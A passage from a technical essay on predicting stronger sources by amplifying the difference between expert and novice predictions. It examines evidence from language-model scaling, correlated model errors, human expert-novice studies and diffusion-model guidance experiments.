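The two QASC rows are the most informative because only the prompt differs. Without the facts, the straight line did as well as the curve. Adding the facts made the questions easier, and the straight line then gained almost nothing over the expert alone, while the curve gained a lot. This is the pattern we would expect from obvious blindness.

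CommonsenseQA is harder to interpret. Ordinary contrast improved perplexity by 2.2, while the real 12-billion-parameter model improved it by only 0.24. From this comparison, we can't tell whether the contrast predicted the output of a far larger model or removed a fault that has little to do with size, such as a preference for common words.

Results for two other model families, OPT and Qwen1.5, were mixed. In OPT, the 13-billion-parameter model had worse perplexity than the 6.7-billion one on CommonsenseQA, QASC and two other tests, so size was a poor measure of skill.

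Fitting the curve separately for each question, without retraining the small model, barely improved on the expert alone. Using a more flexible curve made the results worse, as did fitting the curve to logits instead of probabilities. The researchers suspect that the probabilities are too noisy for detailed curve-fitting. Someone with three grades of labelers is therefore unlikely to recover a reliable curve for each question. These results are from 2024 and used models that were small for the time.

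### How answer probabilities change with scale

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely each question's scores followed the computation used in training, across five model families. For about 90% of the questions in a science set, the log-probability of the right answer among all possible tokens had a correlation above 0.75 with computation. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total for the listed options, only 40% of questions passed the same threshold.

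The difference comes from the wrong answers. Larger models tend to give more probability to all the listed options, but for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. Amplification has to renormalize over the options, so the relevant figure is the less predictable one, which depends on the wrong answers too. A high correlation also shows only that scores rise steadily, not that they rise in a straight line.

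*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against straight lines. Wang tracked the loss on individual tokens (minus the log-probability of the correct token) over more than a hundred training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The losses followed S-shaped curves, with most of the improvement in a short stretch. Average loss still fell smoothly because different tokens improved at different times. If the novice came before one of these steep improvements and the expert came after it, the contrast between their predictions would be large just as the improvement was ending. If both came after it, there would be almost no contrast.

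Scores on whole tasks are irregular too. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found that, after a simple transformation of the training loss, performance followed a straight line in only 18. In the others it fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, was too noisy, or showed too little trend. On CommonsenseQA, performance changed direction in one research group's experiments and improved cleanly in another's. The groups differed in details such as the number of answer choices, so a check in one format may not hold in another.

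Part of the irregularity comes from scoring answers only as right or wrong. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the probability of the correct choice often improves more predictably than accuracy does. But according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), better measures reduce the irregularity without eliminating it.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), by contrast, reports that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in training computation if the amount of training text per parameter stays fixed. This suggests that accuracy can be predicted from computation, but not with a log-linear form. Each doubling of computation brings the logarithm of accuracy closer to zero by the same percentage, so the gains get smaller, much as in Chang and colleagues' curve.

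There may be no single curve that suits every task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learned to extrapolate from other models' records. The network's average error in predicting accuracy on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped logistic curves.

### Hiding the best source

A user with three sources of increasing skill can test whether log-probabilities change in a straight line with skill. The user predicts the best source's answers by amplifying the middle source against the weakest, then compares the prediction with the best source's real answers. The right λ for this test is the skill gap between the best and middle sources divided by the gap between the middle and weakest. This gives 1 if the three are equally spaced in skill, and 2 for models of 1, 10 and 1,000 billion parameters if log size is the scale.

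Suppose the average log-odds of the right answer are 0.2, 0.9 and 1.3 at three equally spaced grades. A straight line through the first two predicts 1.6 for the third, which is 0.3 too high, because the gain shrank from 0.7 to 0.4, a factor of 0.57. A straight line through the last two, extended one step past the best source, predicts 1.7. If gains keep shrinking by the same factor, the next one is only 0.23, which gives about 1.53. The log-odds would then never exceed 1.83, however much skill increased, but the line through the last two grades passes that level before λ reaches 1.5.

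The spacing between skill levels has to come from something other than the scores being tested. Otherwise we could always choose skill levels that put the three averages on a line. For models, size provides a spacing in advance. For human labelers, we can estimate the spacing from half the questions and run the test on the other half.

Averages across questions can also hide failures. Suppose the log-odds on one question rise by 1 between the first two grades and then stay the same, while on another they stay the same and then rise by 1. The average rises by 0.5 each time, which is a straight line, but the prediction for the best source is 1 too high on the first question and 1 too low on the second. Wang's results suggest that language models often behave like this. The comparison should therefore be made question by question, for example by averaging the KL divergence from the best source's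 real answers to the predicted ones. If the middle source's answers are closer to the best source's than the prediction is, extrapolating along the straight line is worse than not extrapolating.

Noise matters more here than in a simple comparison of scores. The gap between the real and the predicted value is the third average minus twice the second plus the first. If the three averages have independent errors of equal size, the standard error of the gap is about 2.4 times that of each average. With a standard error of 0.1 for each grade, the shortfall of 0.3 in the example could be due to chance.

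The test compares answers with the best source's, not with trusted answers, so it can use every question the sources have answered. Without trusted answers, though, it can't show whether the truth has the steepest slope. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that the line continues past the best source. The curves fitted in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) matched the overall trend reasonably well but had comparatively large errors for the models trained with the most computation, which is where any extrapolation would start.

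The test can also reject a pair that would have worked. In the earlier example with three grades, amplifying the intermediates against the novices predicts that 16% of experts choose the right answer, but 60% do. Amplifying the experts against the intermediates still raised the right answer's probability to 80%. If the test fails, the log-linear form is no longer a reason to trust amplification, so its use would have to be justified with trusted answers.

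## Counterexamples: experts and novices who fail in unrelated ways

An expert can be more accurate than a novice overall but further from the truth on the questions that most need correcting. The four cases below use questions with two possible answers, one of which is certainly true. With only one wrong answer, the wrong answer gains faster than the right one exactly when the expert is further from the truth than the novice.

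### A mistaken doctrine

Until the 1980s, doctors blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Researchers then found that a bacterium was the usual cause. Suppose someone had asked beforehand whether an infection causes most ulcers. Experts who had learned the stress and acid explanation might have given the right answer a probability of 0.3, while novices who were guessing might have given it 0.5.

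The experts' log-odds are −0.85 and the novices' are 0, so the contrast is −0.85. The probability of the right answer falls to 0.16 with λ = 1 and to 0.03 with λ = 3. Training moved the experts away from the truth, and amplifying the contrast moves the prediction further away.

You can't tell from the predictions alone that the experts' shared doctrine is false, because the predictions would be the same if it were true. One sign of the error is that experts do worse than novices on a topic's questions with trusted answers. Those answers must not depend on the experts' shared beliefs, because anyone who used the doctrine to write the answer key would count the experts' mistakes as correct.

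### A mixture of good and bad questions

A mistaken doctrine usually affects only some questions. Suppose that on 80% of questions, the expert assigns the true answer a probability of 0.8 and the novice assigns it 0.6. On the other 20%, the expert assigns it 0.3 and the novice 0.5, as in the ulcer example. The table shows the results of amplification. Log loss equals the KL divergence when one answer is certainly true.

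| λ | True answer, 80% of questions | True answer, other 20% | Accuracy | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.419 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 80% | 0.414 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.444 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 80% | 0.695 |

Accuracy stays at 80% for every λ of zero or more, because amplification never changes which answer is more probable. It only makes the predictions more confident, including the 20% that are wrong. Log loss improves slightly for small λ, but it is worse than the expert's alone once λ exceeds about 0.55. At λ = 3, every prediction is at least 97% confident.

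The average probability on the true answer can hide this. It rises from 0.70 at λ = 0 to 0.80 at λ = 3, so a user who tracked only that number would keep increasing λ. A better check is to split the trusted questions by topic and compare expert with novice in each. If the bad 20% of questions all belong to one recognizable topic, using the novice's prediction on that topic and λ = 1 on the others halves the log loss, to 0.210. If the user can't tell which questions are bad, the best choice is a λ near 0.25, which gains almost nothing.

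### A shared blind spot

Suppose both sources learned from the same faulty textbook and both assign probability 0.3 to the true answer. The contrast is zero, so the result is 0.3 for every λ. Averaging the two or adding more experts who read the same book doesn't help either.

The expert and novice probably share a blind spot if they agree closely with each other but not with the trusted answers. Without trusted answers, we can't distinguish a shared blind spot from a question they both get right.

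### Independent slips

In the last case, neither source has a systematic fault. Without slips, both would give the true answer 0.8, which is log-odds of 1.39. On each question, a random slip moves the expert's log-odds up or down by 1 and an independent slip moves the novice's up or down by 2. The four combinations are equally likely:

| | Expert | Novice | λ = 1 | λ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
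| Both slip up | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Expert up, novice down | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.995 | 0.86 |
| Expert down, novice up | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Both slip down | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Average log loss | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.29 |

The expert always favors the true answer. Amplification with λ = 1 picks the wrong answer a quarter of the time, when the expert errs low and the novice errs high, even though both still favor the right one. It doubles the expert's error and adds the novice's, so its predictions are worse than the novice's. Giving the novice a weight of one fifth (λ = −0.2) lets the errors partly cancel, so the predictions are slightly better than the expert's.

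A user can detect this case without trusted answers by collecting a second set of predictions, from new labelers in the same two groups or a fresh run of the same models. If a source's second set differs from its first by about as much as the expert differs from the novice, most of the contrast is noise. Using four times as many labelers roughly halves that noise.

### Averaging and voting need the opposite kind of error

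Majority voting and averaging work best when errors are unrelated. If three labelers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. If they always err on the same questions, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one labeler alone. Using the contrast between expert and novice predictions instead requires related errors, with the novice's larger than the expert's, so that we can infer the direction of the expert's error from the novice's.

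For a given expert and novice, the same data can't favor both moving toward the novice and moving away from it. Average squared error and average KL divergence are both convex in λ, so if a small step from λ = 0 toward the novice reduces either one, every step away from the novice increases it.

The two methods can still be used together. Averaging the predictions of many experts, and separately those of many novices, removes individual errors. The difference between the two averages may then correct an error that all the experts share.

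### A novice that was too simple

An early example of unrelated errors comes from Li and colleagues, who in 2022 looked for the best novice for contrastive decoding. Smaller novices had worked better, so they tried an extreme case, a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it. They scored the generated text with MAUVE, which measures how closely it resembles human text (higher is better). Text generated with the trigram novice scored 0.73. In their main tests with GPT-2 models, text generated with the smallest GPT-2 as novice scored 0.92 to 0.94, and ordinary sampling from the expert alone scored 0.87 to 0.91.

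The researchers concluded that a trigram model makes too many mistakes to be useful for identifying the expert's. Large and small neural models, by contrast, both repeated themselves, but to different degrees. When the models always chose the most probable continuation, 71% of four-word sequences were repeats in text from the largest GPT-2, compared with 40% in text from the much larger GPT-3.

A novice can also be too good at the task. For summarizing documents, Li and colleagues found that using a small trained summarizer as the novice worked worse than using a uniform distribution, which is equivalent to using no contrast. They suggested that both models' most probable summaries were already good, so the difference between the models didn't highlight faults. These results concern the quality of text from models that are now obsolete, and they provide little direct evidence about truth.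 But Karras and colleagues later found that guidance also failed to improve image generators when the two networks were damaged in different ways.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Most recent evidence suggests that language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If models picked among the wrong answers at random, the figures would be 33% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even after adjusting for company and size.

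Random picking is a weak baseline, though. If one wrong answer attracts 70% of mistaken people and two others attract 20% and 10%, two people who err independently still agree 54% of the time. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed the same leaderboards with a baseline that allowed each answer option to have its own difficulty. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative.

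They could not tell whether this meant the models were less alike than they had seemed. The difficulty estimates came from the models' own answers, so a mistake common to all the models would look like a difficult question. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, the correlations looked like noise, but the correlations reappeared when they added other companies' models.

This dispute is about why models make the same mistakes. It matters less for amplification, because the error slope depends on the errors themselves. If every model is prone to the same wrong answer, their errors are related whether we attribute them to the question or to similar training.

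The same pattern appears in numerical estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 models to estimate 529 quantities of the kind found in back-of-the-envelope calculations. The models tended to miss on the same questions and in the same direction, with correlations of about 0.65 between pairs of models after the influence of extreme values was limited. Averaging 30 answers from one model typically reduced its error by only 1.7%. If the answers had been right on average for each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%. So independent slips, the fourth case above, account for little of the error in these models.

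Voting helps less when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark study of 15 models, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine models used as judges, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

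These correlations have exceptions that can matter. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. But in their weak-to-strong experiments, strong models trained on correct answers reached about 86% accuracy. The researchers estimated that adding the knowledge found only in the weak models would raise this by 2.9 percentage points, or about a fifth of the strong models' errors. On any two-answer question where the weak model is right and the strong one is wrong, amplification lowers the true answer's probability.

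Very weak models can also behave like the guessing novices in the ulcer example. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy, offers three kinds of wrong answer, some more tempting than others. When models erred in Arabic, they most often chose the most tempting kind. In Amharic, where they performed near chance, their errors were split almost evenly among the three kinds, at 33%, 35% and 32%.

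Some guessers favor a particular letter instead. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models that overall skill didn't explain. The largest was a preference for certain answer letters, which stayed with those letters when he rotated the options. This pattern depended on one model with about a billion parameters, which someone might choose as a novice.

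### Why agreement on a wrong answer is not enough

Suppose that an expert and a novice both choose the same wrong answer to a two-answer question, and the expert gives the true answer 0.3. The effect of amplification depends on how strongly the novice holds the mistake:

| Novice's probability on the true answer | After amplification, λ = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 |
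| 0.4 | 0.22 |

All four rows count as agreement on a wrong answer in a study like Kim and colleagues'. Amplification corrects the mistake in the first row, reduces it in the second, leaves it unchanged in the third and makes it worse in the fourth.

No vote could produce the result in the first row. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that any method that returns one of the models' own answers must fail when every model is wrong. All 67 models tested, including the strongest available in mid-2026, were wrong on 17 of 330 competition math problems. Amplification can still produce the right answer in such cases, but only if the weaker models favor the shared mistake more strongly than the better ones do.

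Correlations between right-or-wrong scores don't reveal this either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If their error rates are p and q and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

rate of shared error = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

If two models had error rates of 5% and 10% and erred independently, they would share an error on 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors would raise this to about 2.5%. These figures measure how often the models are wrong but not how much probability each puts on the mistake.

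A more capable model may be more confident in its mistakes than a weaker one. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, had GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini answer 48 GPQA questions 20 times each. Both got 48% right by majority vote, but GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer 89% of the time and the smaller model 82%. In a larger set of runs, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in every run on 28% of questions, and the smaller model on 14%. If someone chose GPT-4.1 as the expert because of its size, contrasting the two models would often strengthen GPT-4.1's mistakes. Checking accuracy would have ruled the pair out, because GPT-4.1 wasn't more accurate on these questions.

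When estimating numbers, every model that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching near two million. For each tenfold increase in the true value, the error shifted downward by 0.21 orders of magnitude in the least affected model and 0.48 in the most affected. If this were the only source of error, the most affected model's errors would be 2.3 times the least affected model's, and λ = 0.78 would remove them.

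But this tendency typically explained only 17% of the variation in a model's average error from question to question. The four largest models also fell within the range of the others, so a larger model isn't necessarily less prone to it. If two models' errors have a correlation of 0.65, the error slope exceeds 1 only when the weaker model's typical error is more than 1.5 times the stronger one's.

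### Human experts and novices

Data comparing the mistakes of human experts and novices are scarcer. In *Performance and confusion effects for gist perception of scenes*, Skog, Schofield and Meese (2025) tested 14 surveyors who make maps from aerial photographs and 14 people without such experience. Participants saw each photograph for a tenth of a second and sorted it into one of 14 categories, such as river, beach or highway. Half the photographs were taken from the air and half from the ground.

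The surveyors were clearly better than the novices only with aerial views. Both groups found much the same categories hard and confused much the same ones. For example, both chose "crop field" far too often for aerial views. The researchers describe this expertise as largely a matter of "degree rather than kind". The main exception was that novices more often mistook aerial views of natural scenes for man-made ones, such as a beach for a highway.

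This is encouraging for amplification, because the novices mostly made the same mistakes as the experts, but more often. However, the comparison is too rough to establish that each confusion was more common among novices, which amplification requires. Each group gave 140 responses per category and viewpoint, so if 8% of novices' responses and 5% of experts' showed a particular confusion, the difference would be about one standard error.

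The same researchers had found a different pattern in *Classification images for aerial images capture visual expertise for binocular disparity*, where people had to tell hedges from ditches in aerial images. Surveyors made better use of the small differences between the two eyes' views, while novices relied more on light and shade. Misleading shadows would therefore fool mainly the novices, and the contrast between the groups would point toward the truth on questions that the experts already answer well. If the difference between the two eyes' views were misleading, it would fool mainly the experts, and amplifying the contrast would enlarge their error. A check made on one task may therefore not hold for another, even with the same kinds of experts and novices.

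## Tests of the scaled-error assumption on image generators

Researchers can give one neural network a known amount of error and another twice as much, which nobody can do with a human expert and a novice. They have tried this on image generators, most of which are diffusion models. In training, a diffusion model receives a real image with random noise added and predicts the clean image, with squared error as the penalty. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, so the prediction with the lowest squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each one is. To create a new image, the model starts from pure noise, predicts a clean image, moves a small step toward it, and repeats this a few dozen times.

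With guidance, an expert network and a novice network make predictions E and N at every step, and the program uses E + λ(E − N). These predictions are numbers, so the error slope applies to them. Researchers usually score the finished images by FID, which compares statistics of thousands of generated images with those of real ones, and a lower score is better. FID describes the images as a group and doesn't measure the accuracy of individual predictions.

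### The same damage in two doses

Karras and colleagues proposed that a weaker version of a network makes broadly the same errors in the same places, only stronger. They called guidance by such a network *autoguidance*. To test the idea, they took a well-trained network with an FID of 2.56 and damaged copies of it, either with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, or by adding extra noise to the network's input. The novice always received twice as much dropout or added noise as the expert.

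| Damage to expert and novice | Expert's FID | Novice's FID | Best FID with guidance | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 5% and 10% | 4.98 | 15.00 | 2.55 | 1.25 (w = 2.25) |
| Extra noise, 10% and 20% | 3.96 | 9.73 | 2.56 | 1.00 (w = 2.00) |

Guidance almost completely undid the damage. If twice the dose produced exactly twice the error, k would be 2 and the best λ would be 1/(2 − 1) = 1. Karras and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their result for extra noise matches this value, and their result for dropout, which corresponds to k = 1.8, is close. The agreement is only rough evidence, because they chose λ by FID rather than by prediction error.

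It also makes sense that guidance improved the score only to about 2.56, because both copies contained the original network's own errors at the same strength, and no λ can remove such errors.

The researchers then damaged the two networks in different ways, with dropout in the expert and extra noise in the novice, or the reverse. Guidance no longer helped, and using the expert alone worked best. The novice was still the more heavily damaged network, so a difference in quality was not enough to make guidance useful.

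### Networks that are weaker for ordinary reasons

The matched experiment had the scaled-error assumption built in. Karras and colleagues also used ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, to test real novices, which are weaker because they are smaller or have had less training.

| Expert | Novice | Expert's FID | FID with guidance | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Smaller, with 1/16 of the training | 2.56 | 1.34 | 1.10 |
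| Small network | Same size, less training | 2.56 | 1.51 | 1.20 |
| Small network | Smaller, same training | 2.56 | 2.13 | 0.80 |
| Largest network | Medium-sized, with 1/3.5 of the training | 1.91 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Small network without class labels | Smaller, with 1/16 of the training | 11.67 | 3.86 | 1.85 |

The largest network's score of 1.25 was a record at the time. The scores with guidance look somewhat better than they should because the researchers chose the settings from roughly 30,000 evaluations and reported the best of three runs, but the gains are too large for this selection to explain. Most of the benefit came from the novice's shorter training, and its smaller size contributed less.

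Training the novice on less data didn't help, and neither did making a novice by artificially damaging the main network. When the researchers stored the main network's weights at reduced numerical precision, a novice with even lower precision didn't help either. This last failure is surprising because the novice seems to have the same fault as the main network, only more severe. Perhaps rounding at two different precisions produces errors in unrelated directions.

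Karras and colleagues also warned that separately trained networks differ randomly, for example in their starting weights and the order of their training data. They expected guidance to work only if the quality gap was large enough to outweigh these differences. They left a proof of the exact conditions to future work.

### Measuring the predictions themselves

Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, tested more directly whether the novice's errors were a larger copy of the expert's, which better images don't establish. They added noise to real images, had both networks predict the clean versions, and calculated which λ gave the lowest squared error, using the same formula as for any numerical prediction.

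For most of the pairs tested, the best λ was zero or negative, far below the settings people use in practice. The published setting for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, λ = 3.5, made the predictions less accurate than the expert's at every step, with up to four times the squared error, even though the finished images improved.

Backour and colleagues looked most closely at a pair from Karras and colleagues' work, in which a small network (the expert) is guided by a smaller one (the novice). The ideal prediction is unknown, so they used a much larger network as a stand-in. The novice's error included only about 0.6 of the expert's error, plus a comparable amount of unrelated error. This fraction, called the error slope, would have to be above 1 for amplification. The guided predictions were most accurate at λ = −0.25, but FID was best at λ = 0.7, where their squared distance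 from the ideal was 2.1 to 2.5 times the expert's and larger than the novice's.

The formulas for numerical predictions give nearly the same result. An error slope of 0.6 and a best λ of −0.25 imply that the part of the novice's error unrelated to the expert's has a mean square 1.44 times the expert's mean squared error. With these values, using λ = 0.7 gives a mean squared error about 2.3 times the expert's.

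The stand-in network has errors of its own, but these should push the measured slope toward 1. With the average of three networks as the stand-in, the slope fell to between 0.29 and 0.54. Developers often smooth a network by averaging its weights over the last part of training. In the one exception to the pattern, a version of the expert averaged over a longer period had a best λ above zero. Both versions came from the same training run, which aligned their errors.

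This is strong evidence against scaled errors in ordinary pairs of networks, but Backour and colleagues measured errors only on real images with added noise. A generator works on its own half-finished images, which may already contain mistakes, and Karras and colleagues had suggested that networks are poorly prepared for such images. The novice's errors could be a larger copy of the expert's on these images even if they are not on real ones, but neither group measured this.

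### Why separate training favors averaging

Backour and colleagues explain the low slope with a simplified model of training. In this model, a network given a noisy image predicts the average of m clean images drawn at random from all those that could have produced it, and better networks have a larger m. The ideal prediction is the average of all the possible clean images, so the network's error comes only from sampling and has a mean square of V/m, where V is the variance of those images.

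Let the expert average 16 images and the novice 4. The novice's typical error is then twice the expert's. If the networks trained on separate images, their errors are independent, and the squared error of the amplified prediction is

(1 + λ)² × V/16 + λ² × V/4

This is lowest at λ = −4/(16 + 4) = −0.2, which gives the expert a weight of 0.8 and the novice 0.2. Each of the 20 images then has a weight of 1/20, so the best combination pools all the images equally. Moving away from the novice would give its 4 images negative weight, although they are as informative as the others.

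Now suppose the novice is an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the expert saved partway through training. The expert's 16 images then include the novice's 4. The expert already gives all 16 equal weight, so the best λ is exactly 0. The squared error at any other λ is

V/16 + λ² × (V/4 − V/16)

At λ = 1 this is V/4, four times the expert's error. The checkpoint is a novice that has no information that the expert lacks, and the error slope for such a novice is always 1.

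Real networks don't retain all their training equally. In tests with two training runs, an early checkpoint behaved like a separately trained network, presumably because the expert had since forgotten most of the images the checkpoint learned from. Only checkpoints with at least half of the expert's training needed noticeably stronger guidance than a separate network, as the model predicts when the checkpoint and expert share training images.

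The model also leaves out systematic errors, such as details that a small network can't represent, which are the errors Karras and colleagues had in mind. It therefore can't rule out scaled errors, but it shows what to expect when sampling error dominates. If sampling error were the only kind, separately trained networks would have an error slope of 0. The measured slope of 0.6 suggests that they share some errors, but not enough for the scaled-error assumption to hold.

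### Restored variance

If guidance makes the predictions less accurate, something else must improve the images. Backour and colleagues start from the fact that an average varies less than the values averaged. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 100. Predicting 50 gives the lowest mean squared error, 2,500. A random choice between 0 and 100 looks more like real data but has a mean squared error of 5,000. A generator with perfect predictions and infinitely many tiny steps could move toward the average at each step and still produce realistic images. Real generators lose some of the variation because they take only a few dozen steps and their predictions are imperfect.

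In the simplified model, the expert's and novice's errors scatter in the same directions as the possible clean images, but less widely. The difference between their predictions therefore has the right shape to replace the missing variation, and a large enough λ gives it the right size. For the independent networks that average 16 and 4 images, the required λ is 1.54. The squared distance from the ideal prediction is then V, 16 times the expert's, so the method restores the variation by making predictions less accurate.

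This suggests choosing λ so that the variance of the guided predictions equals that of real data. Backour and colleagues applied this rule to eleven published generators of images, video, audio and motion. Its guidance weights differed from the developers' own by a median of 12%, and for Stable Diffusion 1.5 it gave 7.44, compared with the published 7.5. In an informal blind comparison with 41 people, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's images at the rule's weight of 4.14 won 75% of the time against its images at 1.6, the weight with the best FID. Adding random noise with the same total variance worsened this model's FID from 21.2 to at least 31.7, so the variation has to suit the particular image.

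The strongest evidence against error correction is that some pairs of models improve in both directions. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and CommonCanvas are image generators trained on different pictures. Moving either model's predictions away from the other's improved its images, while every weighted average of the two did worse than either model alone. Squared error can't follow this pattern, because it is a parabola in λ with a single lowest point.

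Two other pairs gave the same result. So did two networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training, even though neither was an expert or a novice in any useful sense. Amplifying their difference lowered FID, but the gains were small and disappeared when the researchers averaged each network's weights over a longer period.

The variance account doesn't explain why only some pairs improve in both directions. It also ignores the effect of removing the description of the picture, although all eleven generators used the method of Ho and Salimans, in which the novice is the same network without that description. The rule did badly on autoguidance with the largest ImageNet network. It gave λ = 8.45, where a search for the best FID had given 1.05, and raised FID from 4.41 to 30.20. (These figures come from 10,000 images, which gives higher FIDs than the 50,000 that Karras and colleagues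 used.) Backour and colleagues suggest that FID may not reflect what people prefer, but they didn't ask people about these images. Precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, also fell from 0.75 to 0.43, so the rule probably overshoots here.

### Assuming that the next gap resembles the last

In *Weak-to-Strong Diffusion with Reflection*, Bai, Sugiyama and Xie (2025) explicitly make the assumption behind amplification, that the gap between a weak and a strong model resembles the gap between the strong model and an ideal one. Their method, W2SD, removes some noise with the strong model and adds it back with the weak one. Together, these steps move the sample slightly in the direction of the strong prediction minus the weak one.

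The evidence comes from three networks trained for 100, 300 and 500 passes through a set of small images, with the third treated as the ideal. At every noise level, the change in prediction from the first network to the second was at an angle of less than 90 degrees to the change from the second to the third, so a small step past the second network's prediction, away from the first's, moves closer to the third's. This is the condition b > 1, with the third network's predictions in place of the truth. The test can't detect an error that all three networks share and that more training doesn't fix.

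Even when the angle is below 90 degrees, the possible improvement can also be very small. The best λ reduces the squared error by a fraction equal to the square of the angle's cosine, which is 25% at 60 degrees but only 3% at 80.

A second test used pictures of horses and cars. The strong model's training set had 5,000 horses and 2,500 cars, and the weak model's had 5,000 horses and 500 cars. W2SD produced horses and cars in nearly equal numbers, while swapping the models' roles made the imbalance worse.

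If each model reproduced its training data exactly, the strong one would draw one car for every two horses and the weak one would draw one for every ten. Amplification with λ = 0.43 would then give equal numbers, and λ = 1 would give 2.5 cars per horse. Equal numbers count as a success only because the researchers had removed cars from a balanced collection. If the world had twice as many horses as cars, the two models would be the same, but the strong one would already be right and any amplification would make it wrong.

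In the video test, the stronger model did worse than the weaker one on a measure of how much movement the videos contained, scoring 13% against 45%. W2SD improved most other scores but reduced movement to 8%, because it extended all the differences between the two models, including this one.

### A novice trained on the expert's own output

Instead of looking for a suitable novice, one can make one. Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025), in *Neon*, briefly trained a copy of an image generator on the generator's own pictures, which is known to make models worse. They then moved the original away from the copy. They did this with the networks' weights instead of their predictions, so the new weights are

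original + λ(original − copy)

Whether this helps depends on two gradients, each of which gives the direction in weight space that increases a loss fastest. Let g be the gradient of the loss on real data and h the gradient of the loss on the model's own pictures, both calculated at the original weights. Brief training on its own pictures moves the weights by −αPh, where α is the size of the step and P is a matrix that describes how the training method scales its updates. The loss on real data after the reverse move is then approximately

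original loss + λα·s + ½(λα)² × curvature, where s = g·(Ph)

The curvature measures how sharply the loss bends in that direction. A small step helps exactly when s is negative, which means that training on its own pictures makes the model worse on real data. The copy is then wrong in the same direction as the original, but by more. This is the scaled-error assumption, except that it has to hold only along the direction in which the copy moved.

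Alemohammad and colleagues proved that s is negative for a model that is already good, if the sampling program favors outputs to which the model assigns high probability. Most sampling programs do, for example by using a temperature below 1. The generated images then include too many typical ones, and training on them increases that excess.

In the theory behind Neon, s becomes positive for a good model if the program favors improbable outputs, as with a temperature above 1, and the curvature of the loss is similar on real and generated pictures. The model would then improve by training on its own output, and Neon would harm it. So whether the copy is a useful novice can depend on a sampling setting, even if the original model is the same.

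In the usual case, one generator's FID improved from 1.28 to 1.02, a record at the time, for 0.36% more computation. The researchers also tested novices trained on other pictures. For a generator with an FID of 1.97, a copy trained on its own output lowered the score to 1.38, while copies trained on the output of two other kinds of generator lowered it to 1.59 and 1.80. A copy trained on artificially corrupted photographs gave no improvement because its faults were unrelated to the generator's, as with Karras and colleagues' mismatched damage.

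Neon lowers precision and, at moderate λ, raises recall, the share of real images that the generated ones cover. Ordinary guidance does the opposite. Both can reduce FID, and they work well together. For one model, tuning Neon alone lowered FID from 3.30 to 3.01, while tuning Neon and guidance jointly lowered it to 2.01.

### Realistic images and correct answers

The best amount of guidance depends heavily on the goal. Backour and colleagues found these values for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

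| Goal | Best λ |
|---|---|
| Accurate predictions of the clean image | Below 0 at every step except the first |
| Recall | 0, the lowest value tested |
| FID | 0.6 |
| A version of FID based on a newer network | 1.4 |
| Precision, measured with the newer network | 3.1 |
| Match between picture and text prompt | 10.5 |

Any of many convincing pictures will satisfy someone who asks for a picture of a dog, but someone who asks for a patient's blood pressure needs the number closest to the real one. In the pixel example, that means predicting 50, even though no real pixel has that value. A gain in FID is some evidence about truth when the question concerns a whole population, such as how often cars appear in photographs, because FID compares the generated group with the real one. It doesn't show that individual predictions have become more accurate. When Backour and colleagues measured that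 accuracy, most pairs of networks did best with the expert alone or with an average of the two.

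## Using the contrast to train a third model

The contrast can also correct a third source, the student, whose prediction S then takes the expert's place as the starting point:

S + λ(E − N)

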